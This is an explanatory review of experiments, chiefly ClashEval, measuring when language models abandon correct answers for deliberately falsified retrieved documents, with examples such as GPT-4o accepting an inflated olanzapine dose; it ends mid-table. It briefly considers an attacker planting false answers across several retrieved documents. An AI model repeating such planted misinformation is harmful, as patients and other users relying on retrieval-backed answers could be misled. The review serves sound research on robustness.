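# How prior confidence and the size of an error predict whether language models accept contradicting context

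## What happens when a document contradicts what a language model has learned?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. After training on a great deal of text, it can answer many factual questions from the question alone. The knowledge it can state this way is called *parametric knowledge*, which Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, describes as encoded in the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. The model can also use the *context*, which is text supplied in the prompt, such as a web page or an entry from a medical reference work. When the two contradict each other, the model sometimes gives the answer in the context and sometimes the one it learned. Researchers have proposed two main predictors of which answer it gives: how confident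 the model was before it received the document, and how far the document's claim is from the truth.

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" in a passage reporting that the United States declared war on Germany on April 6, 1917, and leaves the rest of the sentence unchanged. A model that reads the altered passage has Germany in its parametric knowledge and Taiwan in its context. In the paper's illustration, the model is asked whom the United States fought in World War I and answers Germany. A single sentence can also create a conflict. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example "The capital of France is London", placed before a factual question.

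Such conflicts matter in practice because many systems now routinely put documents in front of a model. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced this technique, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They proposed it because a trained model cannot easily expand or revise its memory, but documents are easy to replace. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. A retriever picked the passages that best matched a question, and a second component wrote the answer from the question and those passages. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) describes a simpler version, in which an off-the-shelf search system finds Wikipedia text and the experimenters add it to the question.

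A language model can still use its parametric knowledge when it is given documents. On one standard set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly in 11.8% of the cases where no retrieved document contained the right answer. This knowledge helps when retrieval fails, but it can also conflict with what a document says.

A language model should sometimes trust the document and sometimes trust what it learned in training. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) gives the example of the men's football World Cup. A model whose training ended before the 2026 final will have learned that Argentina are world champions, and it should accept a document reporting that Spain beat Argentina in that final. It should keep its own answer if someone has planted a false result in the document, but the two prompts may look much alike.

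### The basic experiment

Contradictions of this kind are rare in the text that real searches return, according to Augenstein, so researchers mostly manufacture them. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the model the question alone and record its reply, the *prior answer*.
2. Take a document that contains the answer and alter the answer in it.
3. Ask the question again with the altered document in the prompt.
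4. Compare the new reply with the prior answer and with the document, and score it as *prior*, *context* or *neither*.

Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) used this design in *ClashEval* to measure both predictors at once. They also gave the model the unaltered version of each document.

The first step is to check what the model answers without the document. A model that gives the document's answer may have abandoned its own, or it may never have had one. Fouilhé and colleagues encountered this problem with Pythia, a family of open research models. When asked who wrote various books, the Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters hardly ever resisted a false author in the prompt. But they also named the right author 0% of the time when the prompt contained no false statement, so they had no correct answer for the false author to displace.

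The prior answer also has to come from a prompt without the document. Some systems ask a model for its own opinion while the retrieved text is in the prompt, and *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) acknowledges that such an answer is not context-free. Longpre and colleagues kept the questions that a model answered correctly with the *unaltered* passage in the prompt, so some of their "original" answers may have come from the passage rather than the model's memory.

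How the experimenters alter the document matters too. They can multiply a number, but they have to choose a substitute for a name, and Longpre and colleagues tried several kinds. In a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven, they replaced him with another person (the fashion designer Mary Quant) or with something of the wrong type (the United Nations). Human graders found 98% of the original passages fluent, compared with 84% of those with same-type substitutes and 16% of those with wrong-type substitutes. A model that ignores a wrong-type substitute may therefore be reacting to the broken sentence as much as to the false claim.

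The *neither* outcome covers refusals, hedged replies and answers that match neither the document nor what the model had learned. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) ran a version of the experiment on five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the models had first given their own answer in the conversation, DeepSeek V3 produced "neither" replies 25.5% of the time, while the other four did so between 0.7% and 5.9% of the time. The scoring could have inflated these rates, because the program looked for matching strings of at least six characters and could miss a correct reply that was only a short surname.

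The main measure from the fourth step is the *context preference rate*, the share of responses that give the answer stated in the context. If 50 of 100 responses repeat the prior answer, 30 give the context's answer and 20 give neither, the rate is 30%. Longpre and colleagues instead reported the memorization ratio, which divides the number of prior answers by the total number of prior and context answers and leaves out the rest. In this example the ratio is 50 out of 80, or 62.5%, from which a reader might infer that the model followed the context 37.5% of the time. The 30% and 37.5% figures describe the same responses, so comparisons across studies have to allow for the difference between the measures.

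### From token probabilities to a confidence score

To test whether confidence predicts the outcome, experimenters must measure the model's confidence. The most common measure uses token probabilities. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the preceding text. The probability of the token it produced indicates how strongly the model favored that token over the alternatives.

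Software usually reports the natural logarithm of this probability, the *log probability*. A value of 0 corresponds to a probability of 100%, as OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023) explains, and less likely tokens have increasingly negative values. Suppose that a model answers a question with "New York City", in three tokens, with these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Log probability |
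|---|---|---|
| New | 0.60 | −0.511 |
| York | 0.99 | −0.010 |
| City | 0.80 | −0.223 |

The three log probabilities add up to −0.744, and their average is −0.248. Raising *e* to that power turns the average back into a number between 0 and 1:

confidence = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃) / 3] = exp(−0.248) ≈ 0.78

This is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, or the cube root of their product. The product itself, about 0.48, is the probability the model assigns to the whole string. It would be a poor measure of confidence because each additional token can only lower it, so answers would look doubtful just for being long. *LUMOS* (2026) uses the same formula and gives removing this length bias as the reason for averaging.

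The score is not a true probability distribution over answers, as *MARS* (2024) points out. It also gives each token equal weight. In the example, "York" is nearly certain after "New", so it raises the average but is little evidence that the model has the right city. The score also depends on which tokens are averaged. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, tested how well it separates a small model's right answers from its wrong ones, mostly on questions whose answers were in a supplied passage. When they averaged over only the answer's tokens, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 80% of the time. When they averaged over everything the model generated, including formatting and explanation, the figure fell to 64%, where 50% is chance.

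Even the better figure leaves many confident errors. High confidence means that the model strongly favors an answer, which may still be wrong. This isn't a problem for the conflict experiment, because a model might hold on to a wrong answer as firmly as a correct one. The experiment uses *prior confidence*, the score of the prior answer in the first step, to predict whether the model will keep that answer.

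### Two opposite errors

A model can make two kinds of error when a document contradicts its prior answer. *Context bias* is adopting the document's answer when that answer is wrong and the prior answer was right, as when a model that correctly answered Germany switches to Taiwan because of the document. *Prior bias* is keeping the prior answer when that answer is wrong and the document is right, as when a model still names Argentina as world champions after reading a correct report of Spain's victory.

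Wu and colleagues define the two as conditional probabilities. Write r(q) for the reply to the question alone, c for the context and r(q|c) for the reply with the context in the prompt:

- Context bias = Pr[ r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is wrong and r(q) is right ]
- Prior bias = Pr[ r(q|c) is wrong, given that c is right and r(q) is wrong ]

These formulas differ slightly from the verbal definitions because they count any wrong reply. If a model correctly answered Germany, then read a document giving Taiwan as the answer and changed its reply to Austria, the formula would count this toward context bias, even though the new answer did not come from the context. The difference can be considerable for models that often give neither the correct answer nor the one in the context.

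Both errors have to be measured together, because a model can avoid one entirely by always committing the other. Suppose a model answers 100 questions without documents and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. An experimenter interested only in misinformation attaches a false document to each of the 60 questions and counts how many answers stay right. If the model ignores all documents, it scores 60 out of 60 and looks robust, even though it would be useless in a RAG system. When the experimenter attaches true documents to the other 40 questions, the model gets all of them wrong, so its prior bias is 100%. A model that copies every document has a context bias of 100% and no prior bias. Wu and colleagues included true documents for this reason.

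A single accuracy figure does not solve the problem, because it depends on the mix of true and false documents. In the example, the model that ignores documents gets 60 of the 100 conflicts right and the copying model gets 40. If the test had included only 10 of the 60 false documents, the copying model would have been ahead by 40 to 10. Wu and colleagues deliberately used far more erroneous documents than a working system would likely receive, and they warn against treating their rates as typical of everyday use.

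### What might predict the model's choice

The two central hypotheses concern the context preference rate. The first is that a model gives the document's answer more often when its prior confidence is lower. The second is that it does so less often when the *deviation*, meaning the distance between the value in the document and a reference point, is greater. Wu and colleagues reported both patterns, after earlier studies had disagreed over whether models generally keep their prior answers or accept the document's. We would expect both patterns if models weighed the two sources by reliability, because a strong prior and an implausible claim each count against the document. But training a model to predict the next token does not obviously teach it to do this, so we need evidence that models behave this way.

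Researchers can measure how far a document's claim deviates from the true answer or from the model's prior answer, which are the same only when the model was right. A system in use can measure only the distance from the prior answer, because it has no access to the true one.

Training text mentions famous people and places more often than obscure ones, so a model may have stored facts about them more firmly. Augenstein describes greater certainty about popular facts as the expected pattern. If so, popularity could stand in for confidence with commercial services that do not return token probabilities. Researchers usually estimate popularity from Wikipedia page views. Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 questions by the monthly views of their subjects, which ranged from 27 to 492,490. Longpre and colleagues varied the popularity of the false answer they inserted, which is different from the popularity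 of the question's subject. Popularity also describes an entity rather than each fact about it. A model may have firmly stored who directed a well-known film but barely stored who edited it.

What hangs on the answers is easiest to see with drug doses. One of the questions that Wu and colleagues put to the model GPT-4o concerned the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference answer was 30 mg. Asked alone, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. With a document in the prompt, it replied as follows:

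| Dose in the document | Relation to the true dose | GPT-4o's reply |
|---|---|---|
| 3 mg | 0.1 times | 20 mg |
| 12 mg | 0.4 times | 20 mg |
| 30 mg | correct | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 1.5 times | 45 mg |
| 300 mg | 10 times | 20 mg |

GPT-4o corrected its mistake when given the correct document and rejected the absurd 300 mg, but it accepted 45 mg, which is one and a half times the true maximum. One question cannot establish a rule, and this one does not fit the second hypothesis neatly, because GPT-4o rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its original answer of 20 mg than 45 mg is. But the example does show a danger. If models catch only large errors, they will accept the smaller ones that a human reader is also likely to miss.

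Real dosing errors can be large. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analyzes 21 reports of staff errors in a neonatal intensive care unit, none involving a language model. Six were decimal point errors, and five of those produced a tenfold infusion rate, in one case 0.3 mL per hour instead of 0.03. A language model that resisted large deviations from its prior answer might reject a tenfold error in a retrieved document, provided that its prior answer was reasonable.

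Whether a model accepts an error probably depends on the type of document as well as the size of the error. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts containing fabricated medical information, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. Reuters reported in *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) that the models accepted mistakes more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media conversations. Models may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong dose in a discharge note than the same dose in a forum post.

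## What did the ClashEval experiment find about confidence and error size?

Wu and colleagues presented ClashEval at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2024. Consistent with both hypotheses, models accepted the document's answer less often when its error was larger and, in the models that report token probabilities, when their prior confidence was higher. The effect of confidence was moderate in most subject areas. Wu and colleagues did not estimate the two effects together, so their results don't show how the effects combine.

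Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) reported an earlier version of the experiment in *How faithful are RAG models?*, which tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and the small open model Mistral-7B. That version includes a table of the confidence effect in each subject area, which the published paper shows in a chart.

### The questions and the altered documents

Wu and colleagues collected web pages and had GPT-4o write a question about each one, along with the answer and the excerpt that contained it. The questions cover six domains:

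| Domain | Source | Questions | Altered versions per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug doses | UpToDate, a medical reference site | 249 | 10 |
| News | Associated Press, March 2024 | 238 | 10 |
| Years | Wikipedia | 200 | 10 |
| Olympic records | Wikipedia, nine sports | 191 | 10 |
| Names | Wikipedia | 200 | 3 |
| Places | Wikipedia | 200 | 3 |

The paper gives a total of 1,294 questions, but these counts add up to 1,278. GPT-4o's reported overall accuracy matches an average over 1,278 questions, so that is probably the number analyzed. With 1,278 questions, there would be 9,980 altered documents, nearly nine in ten of which have a false number or year.

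The answers had to fit a narrow format, such as a dose in milligrams, a four-digit year, or a first and last name, which made it easier to tell whether a reply matched the document. The news questions concerned recent events that the models mostly could not have learned about in training, so a model should usually not have known the answer without the article.

For doses, news figures and Olympic records, the experimenters multiplied the true value by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 3, 5 or 10. They shifted dates by up to 100 years in either direction. The paper describes these shifts as 20 years apart, but an example in the paper's earlier version has shifts of 11 and 77 years. Ten evenly spaced values between −100 and 100 would include both, so the smallest shift may have been 11 years.

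Names and places have no natural scale, so Wu and colleagues used slight, significant and comical changes. In their illustration, a slight change turns Bob Green into Rob Greene, another realistic name. A significant change produces the fictitious Bilgorn Grevalle, and a comical one produces Blob Lawnface. Miami likewise becomes Fort Lauderdale, the invented Marisole or the absurd Miameme.

The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 Flash, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the versions of Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet available in the first half of 2024. The prompts with documents carried a standard instruction to use the retrieved text. (Wu and colleagues also tried stricter and looser instructions on GPT-4.)

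### How often the models accepted a false document

The main results cover conflicts in which exactly one source, the model or the document, was right. In the first three columns of figures below, the model had answered correctly on its own and then received a false document. In the last column, it had answered incorrectly and then received a correct document.

| Model | Kept its correct answer | Accepted the false document | Gave neither answer | Accepted the correct document |
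|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |

Two of the six models tested in ClashEval, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, override their own correct knowledge "over 60% of the time", the rate the paper's abstract gives for models in general. The rates for the other four run from 31.3% to 52.9%, and the simple average of all six is about 49%. The differences between models are too large to be noise. For example, the 95% confidence interval is 57.1% to 64.3% for GPT-4o and 28.2% to 34.6% for Claude Opus.

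Claude Opus accepted false documents less often than GPT-4o but accepted correct ones about as often (90.1% against 90.3%), so its lower rate did not come from distrusting documents in general. General ability doesn't explain the gap either. When the paper appeared, GPT-4o was the top model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, yet only GPT-3.5 accepted false documents more often.

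Llama 3 accepted fewer false documents than GPT-4o, but it also kept its correct answer less often, because in more than a quarter of cases it gave neither its correct answer nor the document's false one. A low acceptance rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a model answers correctly more often.

Prior bias was much rarer: the six models repeated their own wrong answer between 4.1% and 7.4% of the time when given a correct document. In 2024, these models were far more likely to give up a correct answer for a false document than to keep a wrong answer when shown a correct one.

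### Why the paper also lists rates half as large

The paper's summary table lists a context bias of 0.304 for GPT-4o and 0.157 for Claude Opus, which are half of 60.8% and 31.3%. The same relation holds for the other four models and for prior bias.

The figures probably differ because they use different denominators. Suppose a test contains 500 conflicts in which only the model's answer is right and 500 in which only the document is right, and GPT-4o accepts the false document in 304 of the first 500. Dividing 304 by 500 gives 60.8%, the chance that GPT-4o abandons a correct answer for a false one. Dividing 304 by all 1,000 conflicts gives 30.4%, the figure in the summary table. The paper defines context bias as a conditional probability, which matches the first calculation, so a reader who takes 30.4% as the context bias will underestimate it by half.

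The listed rates also leave out wrong replies that match neither source. Applying the formula literally would include them and give rates of 67.3% for GPT-4o and 41.5% for Claude Opus.

Accuracy in the same table is also an average over two equally weighted groups. For Claude Opus it is the mean of 0.585, the rate at which it kept a correct answer, and 0.901, the rate at which it accepted a correct document:

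accuracy = (0.585 + 0.901) / 2 = 0.743

A model would score 50% on this measure by either copying every document or ignoring every document. Llama 3 (50.0%) and GPT-3.5 (53.9%) did little or no better than that, while GPT-4o scored 61.5%.

The equal weighting makes the models' accuracies look further apart than they might be in use. If only 10% of the conflicts involved a false document, the same rates would give GPT-4o an accuracy of 84.5% and Claude Opus 86.9%, shrinking the gap from about 13 percentage points to about 2.4.

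### Larger errors met more resistance

To test the second hypothesis, Wu and colleagues plotted the context preference rate against the size of the alteration and fitted a straight line. The rate fell as the alterations grew. The models that did best overall accepted fewer small errors, and their rate fell faster as the errors grew.

For doses, news figures and records, the horizontal axis is the absolute logarithm of the ratio between two values, so a dose ten times too high is as far away as one ten times too low. For years, the axis is the difference in years, and for names and places it is the grade of the change.

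The paper reports that Claude Opus accepted incorrect information "30% less" often than GPT-4o for the same size of error. This probably means 30 percentage points, since the overall rates in the main results differ by 29.5 points. In relative terms, the reduction is nearly half.

Acceptance depends on the size of the error, so the overall rates depend on which sizes the experimenters chose. Only three of the ten multipliers (0.8, 1.2 and 1.5) change a number by half or less, while four (0.1, 0.2, 5 and 10) change it at least fivefold. GPT-4o's acceptance rate would probably have been higher than 60.8% on documents with mostly small errors, such as slightly outdated statistics, and lower on documents full of misplaced decimal points.

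It is not entirely clear what the distance was measured from. The paper's text describes it as the distance from the model's prior answer to the document's value, but the chart's caption describes it as the distance from the reference answer. The released data match the caption, since *ClashEval Supplemental Material* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) defines the degree of modification as the change to the original answer. The choice matters because the two distances differ when the model's prior answer is wrong, and GPT-4o answered only 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document. In the olanzapine case, for instance, 45 mg is 1.5 times the true maximum but 2.25 times GPT-4o's own answer.

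This part of the experiment paired every question with every alteration in its set, so hard questions did not receive larger errors than easy ones. When models accept the tenfold version of a document less often than the 1.2-fold version, the change in the number is the likely explanation.

### Confidence had a smaller and more uneven effect

For the first hypothesis, Wu and colleagues sorted the prior answers by confidence score into ten equal-width bins between 0 and 1. They computed the context preference rate in each bin and fitted a line whose slope gives the expected change in that rate as confidence rises. In the earlier version, they list these slopes for GPT-4 Turbo. The last column shows the change in the rate that each slope implies when confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

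| Domain | Slope | Change in context preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Years | −0.45 | −18.0 |
| Places | −0.28 | −11.2 |
| Drug doses | −0.26 | −10.4 |
| Olympic records | −0.18 | −7.2 |
| Names | −0.13 | −5.2 |
| News | −0.10 | −4.0 |

For questions about years, the calculation is

change = −0.45 × (0.9 − 0.5) = −0.18

If a model accepted the document's year 80% of the time when its confidence was 0.5 (an invented starting point), the line would predict 62% at a confidence of 0.9. A model that was nearly certain of its own answer would still usually follow the document. The predicted change is smaller in the other domains, and the average slope of −0.23 implies a drop of about 9 points over the same range. GPT-4o and Claude Opus differed by almost 30 points in how often they accepted false documents, so the choice of model could matter more than a large difference in confidence.

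The published paper repeats the range from −0.1 to −0.45, but that range does not hold for language models in general. GPT-3.5 had a slope of −0.71 on questions about years, and Mistral-7B had slopes of −0.77 on years and −0.82 on drug doses. A slope of −0.82 implies that the rate at which the model accepts the context drops by about 33 percentage points as its confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The slope was negative for all three models, but its size varied.

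A model with higher average confidence is not necessarily more likely to resist a contradicting document. In the published experiment, Llama 3 had a higher mean prior confidence (0.73) than GPT-4o (0.68) or GPT-3.5 (0.57), but it was the least likely of the three to keep a correct answer. It also answered only 22.8% of questions correctly without a document, compared with 46.7% for GPT-4o and 34.4% for GPT-3.5. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a score of 0.8 need not mean the same thing in two models. The score can help rank questions by how likely one model is to abandon its answer, but applying it to another model requires a new measurement.

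Scores do not compare well across domains either, as GPT-4o's results show:

| Domain | Correct without a document | Correct with the unaltered document | Mean prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympic records | 62.8% | 92.1% | 0.50 |
| Drug doses | 57.8% | 86.3% | 0.82 |
| Places | 57.5% | 92.5% | 0.88 |
| Years | 54.0% | 99.0% | 0.77 |
| Names | 44.5% | 99.0% | 0.85 |
| News | 8.8% | 97.1% | 0.47 |

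GPT-4o was most often right about Olympic records, yet its mean confidence there was almost as low as for news, where it was nearly always wrong. This may be because a sporting time has many digits and several acceptable formats, so the model spreads its probability over more possible tokens. For names, its confidence was high but many of its answers were wrong. If we fitted a single line to all six domains, part of its slope would reflect differences between domains, such as between sporting times and surnames. Wu and colleagues avoided this by fitting each domain separately.

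The same table shows that GPT-4o still got 13.7% of the dosage questions wrong when the prompt contained a correct document. This was the highest error rate in any domain.

### Adding four more documents

RAG systems usually retrieve several documents, so Wu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o and Claude Opus, adding four documents to each prompt. They chose these documents by embedding similarity, which compares numerical representations of texts to find related ones.

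| Outcome | GPT-4o, one document | GPT-4o, five documents | Claude Opus, one document | Claude Opus, five documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the false answer | 58.2% | 38.3% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Kept its correct answer | 35.5% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 61.8% |
| Accepted the correct answer | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.1% | 77.8% |

GPT-4o accepted false answers about 20 percentage points less often, mostly giving correct answers instead. (The starting rate of 58.2% is slightly below the 60.8% in the main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.) Claude Opus improved little. It kept its correct answers about as often as before, but accepted correct documents 12 points less often and gave more replies that matched neither source.

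The paper concludes that extra documents lower accuracy, but for GPT-4o this depends on the measure. On questions asked with a correct document, accuracy fell from 94.1% to 92.2% for GPT-4o and from 93.9% to 84.3% for Claude Opus. The paper's main comparison uses a balanced measure, which averages the rates for keeping correct answers and accepting correct documents. On that measure, GPT-4o rose from about 63% to 70%, while Claude Opus fell from about 75% to 70%.

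Wu and colleagues did not establish why the extra documents helped GPT-4o. Some of the documents may have contained the true answer and so supported the model's own answer. Or they may only have made the false sentence a smaller part of a longer prompt. If the first explanation is right, the result depends heavily on what a search returns, and an attacker who planted the same false answer in several documents might remove the benefit.

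### What the two curves cannot settle

The straight lines may hide the shape of the behavior. If a model followed documents at a steady rate until its confidence reached 0.9 and then resisted strongly, a line through ten bins would show only a gentle slope. In the earlier version, Wu and colleagues describe "tipping points" at which models return to their prior answers, and they found that these differed between models and domains. A designer needs to know where any such points are, and a slope doesn't show that.

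The bins also hold very different numbers of answers. GPT-4o's mean confidence for places was 0.88, so few of its answers there can have had low confidence scores. If the fit weighted every bin equally, a few unusual questions could have shifted the line. The earlier version lists the slopes without margins of error, so it is hard to tell whether the slope of −0.10 for news differs from zero, or whether −0.26 for doses differs from −0.18 for records.

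The confidence curves cover only models that report token probabilities, which in the published experiment were GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Gemini have no curves, so it's unknown whether Claude Opus, the most resistant model, resisted false documents because it relied more on its confidence or for some other reason.

The experiment also does not show that confidence causes resistance, because the experimenters set the size of each error but only observed the model's confidence. Confident answers tend to be right more often, and they may concern subjects on which the model has more information. A model with detailed information about a politician's career could reject a false date because it clashes with other dates in the document, and it would also be confident in its prior answer. Confidence would then predict resistance without causing it. Prediction may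 be enough for a RAG designer, but it does not show that models weigh a document against their own certainty.

The largest gap is the lack of a joint analysis. The two curves each describe one predictor averaged over the other. A joint model could take a form such as

log-odds of accepting the document = a + b × confidence + c × deviation + d × (confidence × deviation)

The last term would show whether the predictors reinforce each other. If d were negative, a confident model would be especially good at rejecting large errors. If d were zero, confidence would shift the log-odds by the same amount whatever the size of the error. We cannot tell from the published curves whether high confidence protects against a dose that is wrong by half, or mostly against errors that the model would have rejected anyway. For the same reason, we cannot add the 18-point effect of confidence to an effect read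 from the deviation curve.

The earlier version comes closest to such an analysis. It splits the deviation curves into a more confident and a less confident half, and both show the downward trend. But according to the accompanying text, models replaced their *less* confident answers with the document's less often, which contradicts the main result on confidence. This may be a wording error. The published paper does not mention the split.

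Other researchers could fit a joint model, but they would have to collect the language models' prior answers and confidence scores again, because the released dataset's listed fields don't include them. The dataset contains the questions, the original and altered documents and answers, and the degree of modification.

Finally, the questions ask for single facts and the errors are artificial. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the range of alterations based on what they considered reasonable. Natural errors include typos, ambiguous sentences and missing information, which may not fit on a scale from subtle to absurd.

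### Evidence from newer models

No known study has measured both ClashEval curves again on models released in 2025 or 2026. Researchers have reused the dataset for a different purpose. *When to Trust Context* (2025) draws a sample balanced across sizes of error to test a method in which models debate whether a document is reliable. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) uses 10,942 ClashEval records, 89% of them with altered documents, to compare methods for resolving conflicts.

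Their results suggest that false documents remain a problem for small models. With an ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1-8B scored 75 on the unaltered documents and −55 on the altered ones. The score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. These scores don't show how the outcome varied with the model's confidence or the size of the error.

The closest check on newer models uses different questions. Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, asked five models about events between January 2020 and April 2024, before the models' training data ended. They first asked each question without a document. A question counted as known to a model if it answered correctly, and as unknown if it answered wrongly or declined. They then supplied a passage that supported a false answer and recorded how often the model adopted it:

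| Model | Known questions | Unknown questions |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 53.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 76.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 91.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 94.0% |

All five models adopted false answers more often when they had not known the right one than when they had, by about 20 to 43 percentage points. The pattern was similar for questions about events after the models' training data ended, which the models could rarely answer on their own. GPT-5.1 adopted 92.0% of the false answers about these events, compared with 42.7% across all the earlier events.

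The rates for known questions also show that models released after 2024 can still be vulnerable. Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini gave up correct answers more often than GPT-4o had in ClashEval, even though Lai and Huang warned them in the prompt that the passage might be wrong and asked for the answer they believed. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and passages.

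FutureBench supports the first hypothesis indirectly and provides little evidence on the second. Nearly 97% of its false passages give one plausible wrong answer rather than a series of increasingly large errors, so they cannot test whether newer models reject larger errors more often. Lai and Huang also did not measure token probabilities, and whether a model answered correctly is only a rough measure of its confidence.

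## Does a model's confidence predict resistance however it is measured?

Whether confidence predicts resistance depends on how it is measured. Models usually resist contradicting context more when their original answer has a high token probability, or when they give the same answer every time they are asked. Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning, barely predicted resistance in an experiment with three small models. There is only indirect evidence on whether the confidence a model states in words predicts resistance.

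### What each measure misses

In ClashEval, Wu and colleagues measured confidence by average token probability, which depends on how an answer is worded. A model may give nearly all its probability to answers naming James Cameron as the producer of *Titanic*, but divide it among "James Cameron", "Cameron" and "It was James Cameron". The score of any one reply then understates the model's confidence.

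*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy to deal with this problem. The method samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy of the distribution over groups. Suppose that seven of ten answers name Cameron, two name George Lucas and one names Steven Spielberg (invented figures). If we estimate each group's probability from its share of the answers, then

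semantic entropy = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.80

The value is 0 when all ten answers agree and ln 10, or about 2.30, when all ten differ.

Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats consistently. According to *Improving Uncertainty Estimation through Semantically Diverse Language Generation* (2024), it measures the uncertainty within a given model but not the uncertainty about whether that model's parameters are right. A model whose training text repeated a false claim may state that claim in ten out of ten sampled answers, which gives an entropy of zero.

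Stated confidence is the easiest measure to collect, because any chatbot can rate its own answer from 0 to 100, but these ratings tend to be too high. On a set of scientific claims, the average gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence and its accuracy was 23.5 percentage points, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). A score that combined the model's internal certainty with the consistency of its reasoning reduced the gap to 12.9 points.

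Some researchers, including Lai and Huang, instead check whether the model's prior answer was correct. This counts a lucky guess as knowledge and a confident mistake as ignorance. It also requires an answer key, which a system in use does not have. Knowing the correct answer can also do little to help a model resist false context. Pham Van and Tran gave a Qwen model and a Llama model false documents on questions the models had answered correctly without them. Although the models were free to use their own knowledge, they were right only 8.2% and 12.0% of the time.

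### Token probability and sudden changes of mind

The clearest evidence for token probability since ClashEval comes from an experiment with advice rather than documents. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They computed its confidence from the token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy. They then told it that another model, with a stated accuracy, had chosen the other option. (The other model did not exist.)

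When the prompt hid Gemma's first answer, confidence strongly predicted whether Gemma would change its answer. It nearly always switched at low confidence and abruptly stopped switching above a certain level. An S-shaped curve explained 96% of the variation, compared with 69% for a straight line. ClashEval's straight-line fits could have hidden a threshold like this.

The position of the drop depended on the adviser. Gemma became more likely to keep its answer than to change it at these levels of confidence:

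| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence at which Gemma switched half the time | Confidence at which an ideal reasoner would switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| 60% | 0.92 | 0.60 |
| 70% | 0.96 | 0.70 |

With two options, an ideal reasoner sides with whichever source is more likely to be right, so the last column repeats the adviser's accuracy. Gemma's confidence predicted its resistance, but it deferred far too easily. An adviser who is right half the time provides no information, yet Gemma usually deferred to one unless its own confidence exceeded 0.77.

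Resistance depended on whether the model could see its first answer, as well as on its confidence. Gemma changed its answer after opposing advice 85.0% of the time when the prompt hid its first answer and 39.2% of the time when the prompt showed it. Experiments that leave the model's prior answer in the conversation, as one of Jeripity Venkata's did, may therefore find more resistance than experiments that remove it.

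### Confident verdicts in fact-checking

A simpler way to measure confidence is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answer changes. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (Sun, Shang and colleagues, 2026) did this in a test called PAVE (Prior-Aware Verifier Evaluation). Seven models gave verdicts supporting or refuting claims from fact-checking collections such as PolitiFact and Snopes. Sun and colleagues counted a model as confident about a claim only if it gave the same verdict in every run without evidence.

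Prior verdicts fall into four groups by confidence and correctness. Each model then received the genuine evidence if its verdict was wrong, or a false version that GPT-4o had produced from it if the verdict was correct.

| Model | Kept a correct verdict: confident | Kept a correct verdict: uncertain | Corrected a wrong verdict: confident | Corrected a wrong verdict: uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
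| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.7% | 44.1% | 40.8% | 67.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.3% | 48.5% | 43.7% | 60.0% |
| Phi-4 | 49.4% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 60.8% | 29.8% | 47.4% |
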